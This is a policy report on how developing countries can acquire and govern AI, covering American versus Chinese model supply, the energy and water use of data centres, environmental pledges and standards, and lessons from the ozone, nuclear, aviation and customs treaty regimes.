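#### What India can supply

India offers experience and expertise, which are harder to value than what China and the United States offer. It has shown how to add AI to an existing public service, such as screening for diabetic eye disease, and it has teams that build models and tests for many languages. A health ministry in Ethiopia could learn more from that experience than from visiting an American laboratory. But India cannot yet supply other countries with frontier models or computing power on the American or Chinese scale.

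India itself also depends on other countries. It defends each nation's right to shape its own AI, but it needs foreign chips and has moved closer to the United States to secure them. In November 2026, it joined the United States and eight other countries in a further Pax Silica declaration on protecting technology supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

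### How the choice looks to a buyer

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for many countries between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. For a ministry that wants to run a health advice line, the two might compare as follows:

| | American closed model, used online | Chinese open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A charge for each use, normally in dollars | Free to download, but chips, power and staff cost money |
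| Terms | The company can change its prices, rules and model | A licence, often permissive, for a fixed version |
| Withdrawal | The company or the US government can stop the service | Nobody can recall the copy, but new versions may not come |
| Data | Patients' questions go to the company's servers | Patients' questions can stay in the ministry |
| Safety | The company filters requests and can fix faults quickly | The ministry has to add safeguards and keep them working |

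Much of the difference comes from how the ministry gets the model rather than which country it comes from. American companies also release open-weight models, and Chinese companies also sell online services. A ministry that used a Chinese online service would send its data abroad and could suddenly lose access, as with an American one.

#### Price

Chinese models have a clear advantage on price. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, says that recent Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 come close to frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. But running a free model locally can cost a small user more than paying for an online service.

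Suppose the advice line handles 10,000 conversations a day, each 3,000 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments by which companies charge. At $5 per million tokens, the online service would cost about $55,000 a year. Renting a server for a large open model might cost $20 an hour, or $175,000 a year if it runs all the time. The local model would be cheaper only if use more than tripled or a much smaller model were good enough. Ministries could reach that point sooner by sharing the server.

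Exchange rates also affect costs. If the local currency loses a third of its value, a bill in dollars rises by half in local terms. Chatham House describes African initiatives to build shared computing centres, which plan to price their services in local currencies partly for this reason.

#### Withdrawal and data

Blablová thinks sudden changes in American policy, such as the restrictions of June 2026, could make China look like the more predictable partner. Specialists told Tanner and colleagues that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing Chinese and American ones, where American products were less accessible or affordable.

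China's supply of free models is not guaranteed either. García Herrero points out that a company cannot charge much for a model that everyone can run, and that fierce competition has left Chinese developers with thin profits. The specialists already saw a shift towards staged releases, in which a company holds some versions back. A ministry that counts on a better free model every year might not get one, though its existing copy would still work.

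Local control protects data only if the ministry keeps it secure. An American cloud company can be legally required to give US authorities data that it stores abroad, and Chinese companies have to cooperate with their own state's intelligence work. Keeping records under local control avoids both problems, but it does not help much if a hospital's server has an old password and nobody watches for intruders.

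#### The safety rules inside the product

A buyer also imports decisions about what a model should refuse or leave out. An American company's filter may mistake a nurse's legitimate question for a dangerous one and block it. Chinese law requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese models often avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This would matter to a history teacher or a newspaper, though perhaps not to someone seeking advice on malaria.

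On misuse, Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. She adds that WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing of these models. China has some of the expertise for such testing. Tanner and colleagues report that in July, a Chinese state research institute called on organisations worldwide to pool their model evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources.

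The test results for Kiswahili and South Asian languages show, though, that buyers cannot assume a Western brand is safe in their own language. It makes sense to test the exact model and version on local cases before signing a contract, and again after each update. A country that cannot do this has to choose between suppliers largely on price and diplomacy.

### Dealing with more than one supplier

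Kazakhstan belongs to both the Chinese-led WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. Its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. In September, Kazakhstan also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models.

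Kazakhstan's only clear gain so far is a seat in both groups. Helberg did not include it in the examples of projects he gave in June, and Xi did not name the 30 countries that will get the weather system. Still, Kazakhstan has useful minerals and two powerful neighbours, so it has good reasons to keep several partners, and neither China nor the United States required members to stay out of the other's group.

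Kenya has achieved more, especially on safety. It is a founding member of WAICO and belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes. Through that network, its testers have gained experience grading models' answers in Kiswahili. If WAICO gives Kenya access to cheap Chinese models, the country will have people who know how to check them.

Few countries could copy this easily, because each partnership takes officials' time, and using two suppliers means testing two models and training staff on both. A small country could protect itself more cheaply by using one main supplier, keeping its data in a format that other systems can read, and having a modest open-weight model ready in case the main service stops.

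## How does environmental sustainability fit with safety and capacity?

A country that wants to run AI models domestically needs data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Where power cuts or droughts are common, a new data centre may compete with homes, hospitals and farms for electricity and water. Keeping the data centres in rich countries avoids that competition, but it also keeps poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. Environmental rules for AI could therefore protect people in developing countries or hold those countries back, depending on who has to follow them. So far, the main international agreements on the subject have been voluntary.

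### How much electricity AI uses, and where

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that electricity use grew by 17% across all data centres in 2025 and by 50% in AI-focused ones. Total electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

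Data centres have a growing but still fairly small effect on the climate. The IEA expects them to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035. Their effect on a particular town or grid can be much larger, because a data centre uses so much power in one place.

Few of these places are in poorer countries. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI found that developing and emerging economies other than China had half the world's internet users but less than 10% of data-centre capacity. This is changing in some regions. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes Southeast Asia as a critical hub for new AI infrastructure.

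AI data centres are also hard for a weak grid to supply. The IEA reports that their servers' demand can repeatedly swing by more than half of its maximum within a second. For a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre, that means demand rising or falling by 50 MW or more almost at once. Batteries can smooth the swings, but they add to the cost.

A data centre can lower the average price of electricity in a country with spare generating capacity, because a large, steady customer helps cover the fixed costs of the power stations. If supply is already tight, the country has to build more power stations and lines, and households may pay for part of them unless the regulator charges the data centre.

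### Two projects, in Kenya and Uruguay

#### Kenya: how much of the grid?

In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package of investments in Kenya. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would run on geothermal power. The companies planned to start with 100 MW and perhaps expand to 1,000 MW. Even if they don't build all of it, these figures are a useful guide to how much power such a project needs.

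Kenya's peak electricity demand in early 2025 was about 2,300 MW. The first phase would add about 4% to that, which is manageable, but the full project would add more than 40%, roughly as much power as all of Kenya's existing geothermal plants can produce. Unless Kenya built new plants first, other customers would have to use more oil-fired or imported power, or go without. Roughly a quarter of Kenyans already had no electricity at home.

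The companies promised water-saving technology. A 100 MW data centre using 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a commonly quoted average, would need about 4.3 million litres a day. A closed cooling system, which reuses the same water, would need far less.

The package also included digital training and work on AI models in Swahili and English. But a data centre in Kenya does not necessarily give Kenyans computing power, since its owner can rent the chips to customers anywhere. If the government secured 1% of the first phase for local universities and testers, they would have 1 MW, enough to run around 500 advanced chips at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. That would help Kenyan researchers substantially and cost the owner little.

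#### Uruguay: whose water?

Uruguay is richer than most developing countries, but it belongs to the Group of 77 and had one of the clearest disputes over water. In 2023, a severe drought nearly emptied the reservoir that supplies the capital, Montevideo, and the water company mixed salty estuary water into the supply. Google was then planning a data centre nearby.

In July of that year, the Guardian reported that the data centre would use 7.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. The figure came from the environment ministry, which released it only after a university researcher went to court. Google later switched to air cooling. In 2024 it announced that it was starting construction, at a cost of more than $850 million.

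The new design removed most of the direct conflict over drinking water. Air cooling generally uses more electricity, but Uruguay gets most of its power from wind, dams and other renewable sources, so the trade-off was probably worthwhile there. It would be less attractive in a country with plenty of rain and a grid that runs on coal.

The local benefit is harder to see. The investment is about $250 per Uruguayan, but much of it probably pays for imported equipment. The site is in a free trade zone, where companies are exempt from most national taxes, and a finished data centre employs few people. Uruguay may gain faster online services and some skilled jobs, but not control over the computers.

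In Uruguay, residents had to fight for a basic figure on a site's resource use, and the company changed its design after the figure became public. This is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose their water and power needs before a government approves a site.

### What governments have agreed

#### The Environment Assembly's resolution

The UN Environment Assembly, which is open to all UN member states, adopted its first resolution on AI in Nairobi on 12 December 2025. Kenya proposed resolution 7/9, on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, and the EU and Armenia co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages countries to use AI to help the environment and to reduce the damage AI does to it, and asks the UN Environment Programme for a report on the benefits, risks and impacts.

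The resolution is not legally binding, and negotiators weakened it. Kenya, Colombia, Norway and the EU wanted the report to cover AI systems "across their lifecycle", from mining to disposal. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted that phrase deleted, and the final text does not include it. Accounts differ on how much the resolution still covers energy and water. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* calls the result "less ambitious than what we had hoped for" but welcomes the clear mandate for the UN Environment Programme.

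A dispute over finance nearly blocked the resolution. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted money to flow mainly from developed to developing countries, while the EU and Britain wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise encourages partnerships and private investment but does not oblige rich countries to pay. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that the African Group also complained about the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" for technology transfer, which also weakens the UN's AI resolutions and the WTO's promises of help. The United States dissociated itself from every resolution at the meeting.

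#### The Antalya AI Pledge

Türkiye launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* at COP31, the UN climate conference, on 16 November 2026. Governments, companies and other organisations can sign it. The pledge lists four actions: powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably, managing AI responsibly from design to disposal, supporting the measurement of AI's environmental effects, and strengthening finance and computing for climate uses of AI, particularly in developing countries.

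Governments can also choose from a list of optional commitments, such as asking AI providers to disclose environmental data, publishing a national inventory of the energy and emissions of digital technology, requiring cleaner power for AI infrastructure, or training people to build sustainable AI. Most of the commitments begin with the word "progressively", and none has a deadline or a numerical target. The signatories affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations".

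The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, but only nine came from countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large user of AI among those countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The pledge is open for signature until COP32, at the end of 2027.

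ITU, which launched the pledge with Türkiye, says that yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability. But the pledge only invites signatories to take stock of their collective progress at each conference, so a country that did nothing could go unnoticed. World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) calls for stronger accountability, as its title suggests.

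The host's plans show how loose the wording is. Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) reports that Türkiye wants at least 1,000 MW of data-centre capacity by 2030, with at least 60% of the electricity from low-carbon sources. At full use, 1,000 MW would consume about 8.8 TWh a year, so up to 3.5 TWh could come from coal and gas. That mix might still be cleaner than the rest of the grid, and Türkiye has at least published a number that others can check.

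### What the ITU guideline asks an assessor to measure

Countries that want to keep the pledge need a common way to measure AI's environmental effects. In February 2026, ITU published a voluntary guideline for this, L.1801, titled *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems*. It lists its supporting members, which include four Chinese companies, Nokia, the French company Orange, France's telecoms regulator and Colombia.

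The European standards body ETSI developed the guideline jointly with ITU and has its own version with the same technical content. According to ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), the assessor first chooses a unit of service, such as a certain amount of text or transcribed speech, and then adds up the effects of providing it over the whole life of the system:

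| Stage | What the assessor counts |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | Extracting and processing materials for the hardware |
| Production | Making the hardware, and designing, training and testing the model |
| Use | Answering requests, retraining, storing and sending data, and cooling |
| End of life | Disposing of hardware, and deleting or archiving data |

Assessors should base energy figures on meter readings where they can. They have to report the energy used for training separately from the energy used for answering requests, explain their assumptions and estimate the uncertainty. When many services share a data centre or a model, assessors assign each service a share of the total energy.

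Climate change is the only effect that the guideline requires every assessment to include. ETSI recommends a broader approach, but assessors decide whether to cover water, land and minerals. These choices matter a great deal to developing countries. An assessment of Google's original design in Uruguay, for example, could have followed the guideline without mentioning the 7.6 million litres of water.

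The guideline also gives preference to emissions figures for the electricity a company has contracted to buy over the local grid average. For example, a data centre in Johannesburg that buys power under contract from a distant solar farm could report very low emissions even if nearby coal plants have to run harder when the sun is down. Such contracts can help pay for new solar farms, but people who live beside the coal plants would want to see the local figure too.

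An environment minister could use L.1801 to compare two AI systems, but it does not cover national totals, such as how much water all the country's data centres use.

### Cobalt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo

AI hardware also has effects far from any data centre. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised the subject at the UN in September 2026. The country mined about three quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, but China refines most of it. The Congolese government wants more of the processing and profit to stay in the country.

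The Democratic Republic of Congo has already used its market position: in 2025 it suspended cobalt exports to raise the price, then replaced the ban with quotas. The 2026 quota is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024.

This gives the country less power over AI than it might seem. Most cobalt for batteries goes into cars, phones and laptops, and most of the large batteries that support data centres and grids contain no cobalt. The country is also the largest producer of tantalum, a metal used in small electronic parts in servers, which ties it more directly to AI. Because the country supplies these minerals, its government still has a fair claim to be heard on how AI standards treat mining.

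Safety standards and capacity-building efforts currently give environmental sustainability little attention. Under L.1801, an assessor must count the greenhouse gases from mining but can leave out a polluted river in Kolwezi, a centre of Congolese cobalt mining. Governments at the UN Environment Assembly adopted a separate resolution on minerals. Colombia and Oman had proposed it as a step towards a treaty, but many states objected. The final text rules out a new negotiating track, and the UN Environment Programme will hold dialogues instead. Devex's *Governments adopt UNEA-7 resolution on critical minerals and metals* notes that the non-binding text calls for poorer countries to take part equitably in international discussions.

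### Does environmental reporting repeat the cost problem?

A full environmental assessment under L.1801 requires data from chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, as well as people who can interpret it. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026) lists the shortage of experts in both AI and the environment among the main difficulties. A poor country that already lacks auditors for safety standards is unlikely to have many of these experts.

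For the 15-person company in Hanoi that makes software for reading chest X-rays, an assessment under such a rule could cause more emissions than the software itself. If reading each X-ray takes one watt-hour, reading 100,000 a year takes 100 kilowatt-hours, which would produce less than 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide on Vietnam's grid. A consultant's return flight from Frankfurt to assess the software would produce well over a tonne. ETSI allows simplified assessments in some cases, but a buyer or regulator would have to accept one.

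A ministry that uses a foreign chatbot can't calculate its share of the energy used to train the model on its own, because only the developer knows the training total and what fraction of requests come from the ministry. If training took 50 million kilowatt-hours and the ministry sent one in every million requests, its share would be 50 kilowatt-hours. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) found that assessors widely rely on indirect estimates of energy use.

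Environmental reporting would be cheaper and more accurate if the main duty fell on the companies that own the meters. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on every major AI company to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026). A United Nations University study, reported by Business Recorder the same month, urged governments to make standardised reporting compulsory for AI providers. A small customer could then copy the supplier's figure into its own records, and a ministry could compare suppliers before signing a contract.

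### How much energy do smaller models save?

A report by UNESCO and University College London, which the Antalya pledge cites, found that small models designed for one task could use up to 90% less energy than large general ones. Shortening prompts and answers cut energy use by more than 50%, and compressing a model cut it by up to 44%. These are the best results from particular tests, so a typical clinic or ministry might save less energy.

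Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell measured a similar difference in *Power Hungry Processing*, a comparison of 88 models. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, a small specialised model caused 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 requests, while two general models caused 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much. These amounts are all tiny, but the small model also needs cheaper hardware and lowers bills, which would matter more to a rural clinic than the emissions.

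Specialised models also make reporting easier. A ministry that trains a small model on its own computers can read the energy use from a meter. If it adapts a larger model, however, its reported energy use under L.1801 includes a share of the energy used to train the original, so it again needs the developer's data.

Choosing a chatbot only for its low energy use could be a mistake because some small general models have weak safeguards in languages such as Swahili. Adding a small guard model can partly compensate for this while using little extra power.

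Efficiency alone will not stop total energy demand from growing. The IEA finds that energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 because more people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than producing a simple text answer.

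The advice line from the earlier price comparison, which handles 10,000 conversations a day, would use about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year if each conversation took 3 watt-hours. A 100 MW data centre running at full power uses about 80,000 times as much. A government that wants to limit AI's environmental harm should focus on the data centre.

### Should AI standards include environmental limits?

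Supporters of including sustainability in AI safety can point out that environmental harm is harm to people. If a data centre contributes to power cuts in a hospital, patients are in danger even if the AI system it runs works safely. UN resolution 78/265 already includes sustainable development in its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Environmental limits also work best when set before construction, while a company can still change the cooling system or the site.

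A common rule would strengthen small countries when they negotiate. If Kenya alone demanded water figures, a developer could threaten to build in a neighbouring country, but that threat would be much weaker if every country asked for the same figures.

Environmental and safety assessments could share some evidence. For example, a developer could report the amount of computation used to train a model once for both. This figure helps an assessor estimate the model's energy use, and the EU's AI Act also uses it as a sign that a model may pose serious risks.

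One argument against strict environmental limits is that developing countries did little to cause the problem. Developing countries other than China have less than a tenth of the world's data-centre capacity, and the largest AI clusters are overwhelmingly American and Chinese. A strict limit on new data centres would most hurt countries that have yet to build any, while companies that expanded early would keep theirs. Countries that built late would pay more for cleaner power and better cooling, and neither the resolution nor the pledge guarantees them any money for it. The African and Latin American groups at the Environment Assembly wanted it to recognise that countries have different responsibilities, a principle from older environmental treaties.

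Late developers can also argue that AI may save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 (about 3,600 TWh), nearly four times the electricity that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. This is a potential saving rather than a forecast. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier to using AI, so training engineers in poorer countries would help the environment as well as build capacity.

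The argument about responsibility is strong for carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and rich countries and China have emitted far more of it for AI than other countries have. The argument is much weaker for water and local power. A single data centre can worsen shortages in a drought-stricken town even if the country has few others, so residents need protection from the first one built.

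Kenya and Uruguay could meet a clean-power rule more easily than many richer countries, while South Africa and Indonesia, which depend heavily on coal, would struggle. Such a rule could even attract investment to some developing countries.

Putting everything in one agreement also has a political drawback, because adding strict energy limits to an agreement on dangerous models might lose signatures that the safety rules need. The United States rejected the Environment Assembly's resolutions, and Gulf states opposed the wording on AI's lifecycle. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact does not list the environment among its four subjects.

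Host countries can set their own conditions before that agreement is reached. They can require water and power figures before they approve a site, limit water use in dry months and make the operator pay for its grid connection. Enforcing these conditions takes meters and a few trained inspectors, which cost much less than a team that can test frontier models.

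## How have other treaties held unequal countries to one standard?

Negotiators of other treaties have persuaded poorer countries to accept common rules by offering them extra time, help with costs or visits from experts. The regimes on ozone, nuclear weapons, aviation and customs all offer at least one of these, and nearly every country belongs to each. The ozone treaty has had the best results, but it dealt with a much easier problem than AI. AI negotiators could borrow more from the less famous arrangements for aviation and customs.

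### Ozone: a delay, a fund and a trade ban

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty bans. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

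Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. The delay did little harm at first because these countries used so little of them. But China and India were about to make fridges for hundreds of millions of people, and both stayed out of the treaty until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

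The Multilateral Fund, set out in Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol, pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning the extra costs they have only because of the treaty. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. If the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of each group, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans members from trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and restricts trade in products that contain them. A country that refused to join would therefore lose suppliers for its factories and foreign customers for its fridges. It could regain this trade by joining or by showing that it already complied with the treaty's rules.

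#### How to calculate an incremental cost

Take a hypothetical factory that makes 400,000 fridges a year. It has to replace its cooling gas, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), with isobutane, which does far less damage to the climate but can catch fire. The invented figures below follow the fund's general method:

| Item | Cost or saving |
|---|---|
| New filling machines and leak detectors | $300,000 |
| Ventilation and gas alarms | $150,000 |
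| Training and a safety inspection | $50,000 |
| Dearer compressors for one year, at $0.50 per fridge | $200,000 |
| Cheaper gas for one year, at $0.30 per fridge | −$120,000 |
| Incremental cost | $580,000 |
| Deduction for the 25% of the factory that a company from a rich country owns | −$145,000 |
| Grant | $435,000 |

If the owner also built a second production line, the fund would not pay for it, because the treaty did not make it necessary. The factory used 40 tonnes of HFC a year, so the grant comes to about $11 per kilogram of annual use eliminated. The fund can compare that figure with the cost of similar projects and reject those that are too expensive.

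#### What the fund has achieved

By June 2026, the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86% of them, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It had paid out $3.9 billion, some of it to set up national ozone units, small government offices that collect data and make sure importers and factories follow the rules.

The fund also estimates that developing countries avoided emissions equal to 51.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1995 and 2021, at a cost of $0.07 a tonne. To get that figure, the fund seems to have credited itself with every tonne, although some factories would have switched anyway once the old chemicals became hard to buy.

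Donors have kept paying. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much funding developing countries will need to comply, and governments then negotiate a budget. The budget rose from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund.

However, most of the money goes to countries that use larger amounts of the chemicals. Those that use only small amounts have received about 9% of the money approved for individual countries. That makes sense for a treaty meant to eliminate the chemicals, but an AI fund that allocated money the same way would favour countries with large AI industries, such as India and Brazil, over the least-equipped countries that the proposed Global Fund for AI is meant to help.

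Paying for a plan also does not guarantee that a country will keep to it. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 because these gases warm the climate. The environmental campaign group EIA (2025) found that 14 of 122 countries with recent data had used more HFCs than their baseline, the level from which they are supposed to make cuts. Eight of the 14 already had an approved plan.

National reports can be wrong too. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists could detect the rise because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air. The fund's committee agreed in July 2026 to pilot projects that improve such monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting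 of the Executive Committee* (2026).

### Nuclear technology: inspections in return for help

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, while all other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

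The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out both sides of this bargain. Its safeguards inspectors check a country's declarations by weighing and sampling nuclear material and by using seals and cameras. Because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb, inspectors know roughly how large a discrepancy matters. Its technical cooperation staff help countries use nuclear methods to treat cancer, breed crops and find groundwater.

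The agency's funding for safeguards, such as inspectors' salaries, is more secure than its funding for technical cooperation, such as new equipment for cancer clinics. Money for safeguards comes mainly from the regular budget, to which every member has to contribute, and has recently amounted to around €150 million a year. Technical cooperation depends mostly on a voluntary fund with a yearly target of around €90 million. The agency suggests a share for each member, but a member can pay less.

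Developing countries have complained about this for decades. In the agency's meetings, the Group of 77 and China ask for technical cooperation money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". They want the agency to treat help as one of its main duties rather than as a favour from donors. Supporters of the present system reply that inspections protect every country, and that poorer members have long had a discount on their share of the safeguards bill. Both points are fair, but neither explains why only inspections should have guaranteed funding.

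Many developing countries also object to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which about 50 countries agree on what nuclear equipment to withhold from others. In 2008, the group made an exception for India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb then had reason to ask what they had gained. Pakistan, which has warned about gatekeeping in AI, knows this history well because it also built a bomb outside the treaty but got no exception.

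In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, along with military alliances that made a national bomb seem unnecessary. The treaty's greatest weakness is that a country can use the help it receives with civilian nuclear technology and then leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can also miss sites that a government hides, as they did in Iraq before 1991. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

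### Aviation: one standard and a published score

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the same minimum standards for all its 193 member states. A government that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO. Members have to recognise each other's pilot licences and aircraft certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. Because of this mutual recognition, a pilot does not need a new licence for every country on a route.

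Recognition is safe only if governments check their own airlines, so ICAO audits the governments. Its auditors worked from a list of 790 questions in 2022–24, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. A country that does not make aircraft, for example, can skip the questions about designing them.

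The questions cover eight elements of oversight, and the table shows four of them. The last column is a simple average of all eight. For the world as a whole, this average is within one point of ICAO's official score.

| Region (end of 2024) | Aviation law (%) | Qualified staff (%) | Continuing inspections (%) | Fixing safety problems (%) | Average of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85 | 67 | 77 | 70 | 77 |
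| Middle East | 84 | 63 | 68 | 61 | 75 |
| South America | 78 | 66 | 62 | 64 | 73 |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 75 | 64 | 58 | 57 | 66 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 69 | 57 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
| Western and Central Africa | 83 | 61 | 48 | 36 | 63 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74 | 60 | 46 | 38 | 61 |

Western and Central Africa does almost as well as Europe on aviation law, but only about half as well at fixing the problems that inspectors find. Governments that copy foreign AI laws should expect similar trouble enforcing them.

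The world average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69% for 2025. Africa's average that year was 62.2%, according to the African Civil Aviation Commission's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026). But Nigeria's score rose from 70% to a preliminary 91%, which suggests that a lower-middle-income country can run a very good regulator for a technology it mostly imports.

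#### What happens to a state that fails

When a government cannot show that it complies, ICAO records a finding and the government has to plan a correction. The finding stays open until ICAO has checked the evidence. If the deficiency is urgent and poses an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records one new case that year.

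ICAO cannot ground an airline itself, but other governments can act on what it finds. In June 2015, for example, ICAO published a significant safety concern about Thailand, and Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. In December, after its own review, the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand rebuilt its regulator, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

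A government that struggles to meet the standards can also get help. According to ICAO, the African Development Bank paid for experts to visit Zimbabwe twice in 2025 to help resolve a significant safety concern. Small states can delegate inspections to a regional body, such as the East African Community's aviation safety agency, but each government remains responsible for the result. ICAO now assesses these regional bodies too, if they volunteer and pay for it.

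Publicity, pressure and help together seem to have worked in Africa, where the number of significant safety concerns fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025. It is harder to show how many lives the audits have saved. Fatal accidents worldwide have fallen far since the audits began in 1999, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

ICAO's auditors find problems faster than governments fix them. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that auditors recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. Some audit scores are so old that ICAO is considering whether they should expire, and by the end of 2024 it had never audited six countries, including Somalia and South Sudan. The penalties are also uneven, because a ban by the United States or the EU can ruin an airline from a small country, while the small country can't make a comparable threat.

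### Customs: countries choose their own timetable

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, commits members to simpler and faster customs procedures. Rich countries had to apply all of it at once. Each developing country sorted the agreement's 36 main provisions into three categories:

| Category | What the country says | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| A | It can comply now | February 2017, or a year later for the least developed countries |
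| B | It needs more time | On a date the country sets |
| C | It needs more time and outside help | On a date the country sets, once it has gained the capacity through that help |

For example, a small country might put online publication of its customs rules in category A, electronic payment of customs duties in B, and a single website for all import documents in C. Unlike the Global Digital Compact, the agreement makes obligations depend on capacity. A developing country does not have to apply a provision until it has the capacity to do so.

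Donors' obligations are less clear. The Enhanced Integrated Framework (2019), a programme that supports trade in the poorest countries, describes a legal obligation to help the least developed countries with their category C needs. But donors agreed only to "facilitate" help "on mutually agreed terms", so a donor can still refuse a particular request.

Members completed a review on 4 December 2026 that put the official overall implementation rate at 89.6%, up from 71.6% at the end of 2021. For the least developed countries, the rate rose from 34.2% to 72.3%, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026). Thirteen developing countries had carried out 41 category C measures with their own money instead of waiting for aid.

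But the rates are based on governments' own reports. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, compared these reports with assessments in 26 developing countries. In 77% of cases, the country had done less than it had told the WTO. UNCTAD warns in *Trade facilitation reforms are moving forward, but weak monitoring could slow progress* that inaccurate reports can also send aid to the wrong places.

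Some of the reports reflect real progress. In Kenya, the time cargo spends in port fell from about 11 days to three or four, helped by a national committee that got the responsible agencies to work together. Traders can see a result like that without relying on what their government reports to Geneva.

Aid is the other weak point. The WTO runs a small facility for members that cannot find a donor elsewhere. In 2025, it approved only six of 13 eligible grants to carry out reforms, and in 2026 it planned to concentrate on existing grants because of its budget, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. It is fair that a country can stay in category C for years without breaking any rule if aid never comes, but its traders still have to wait at the border.

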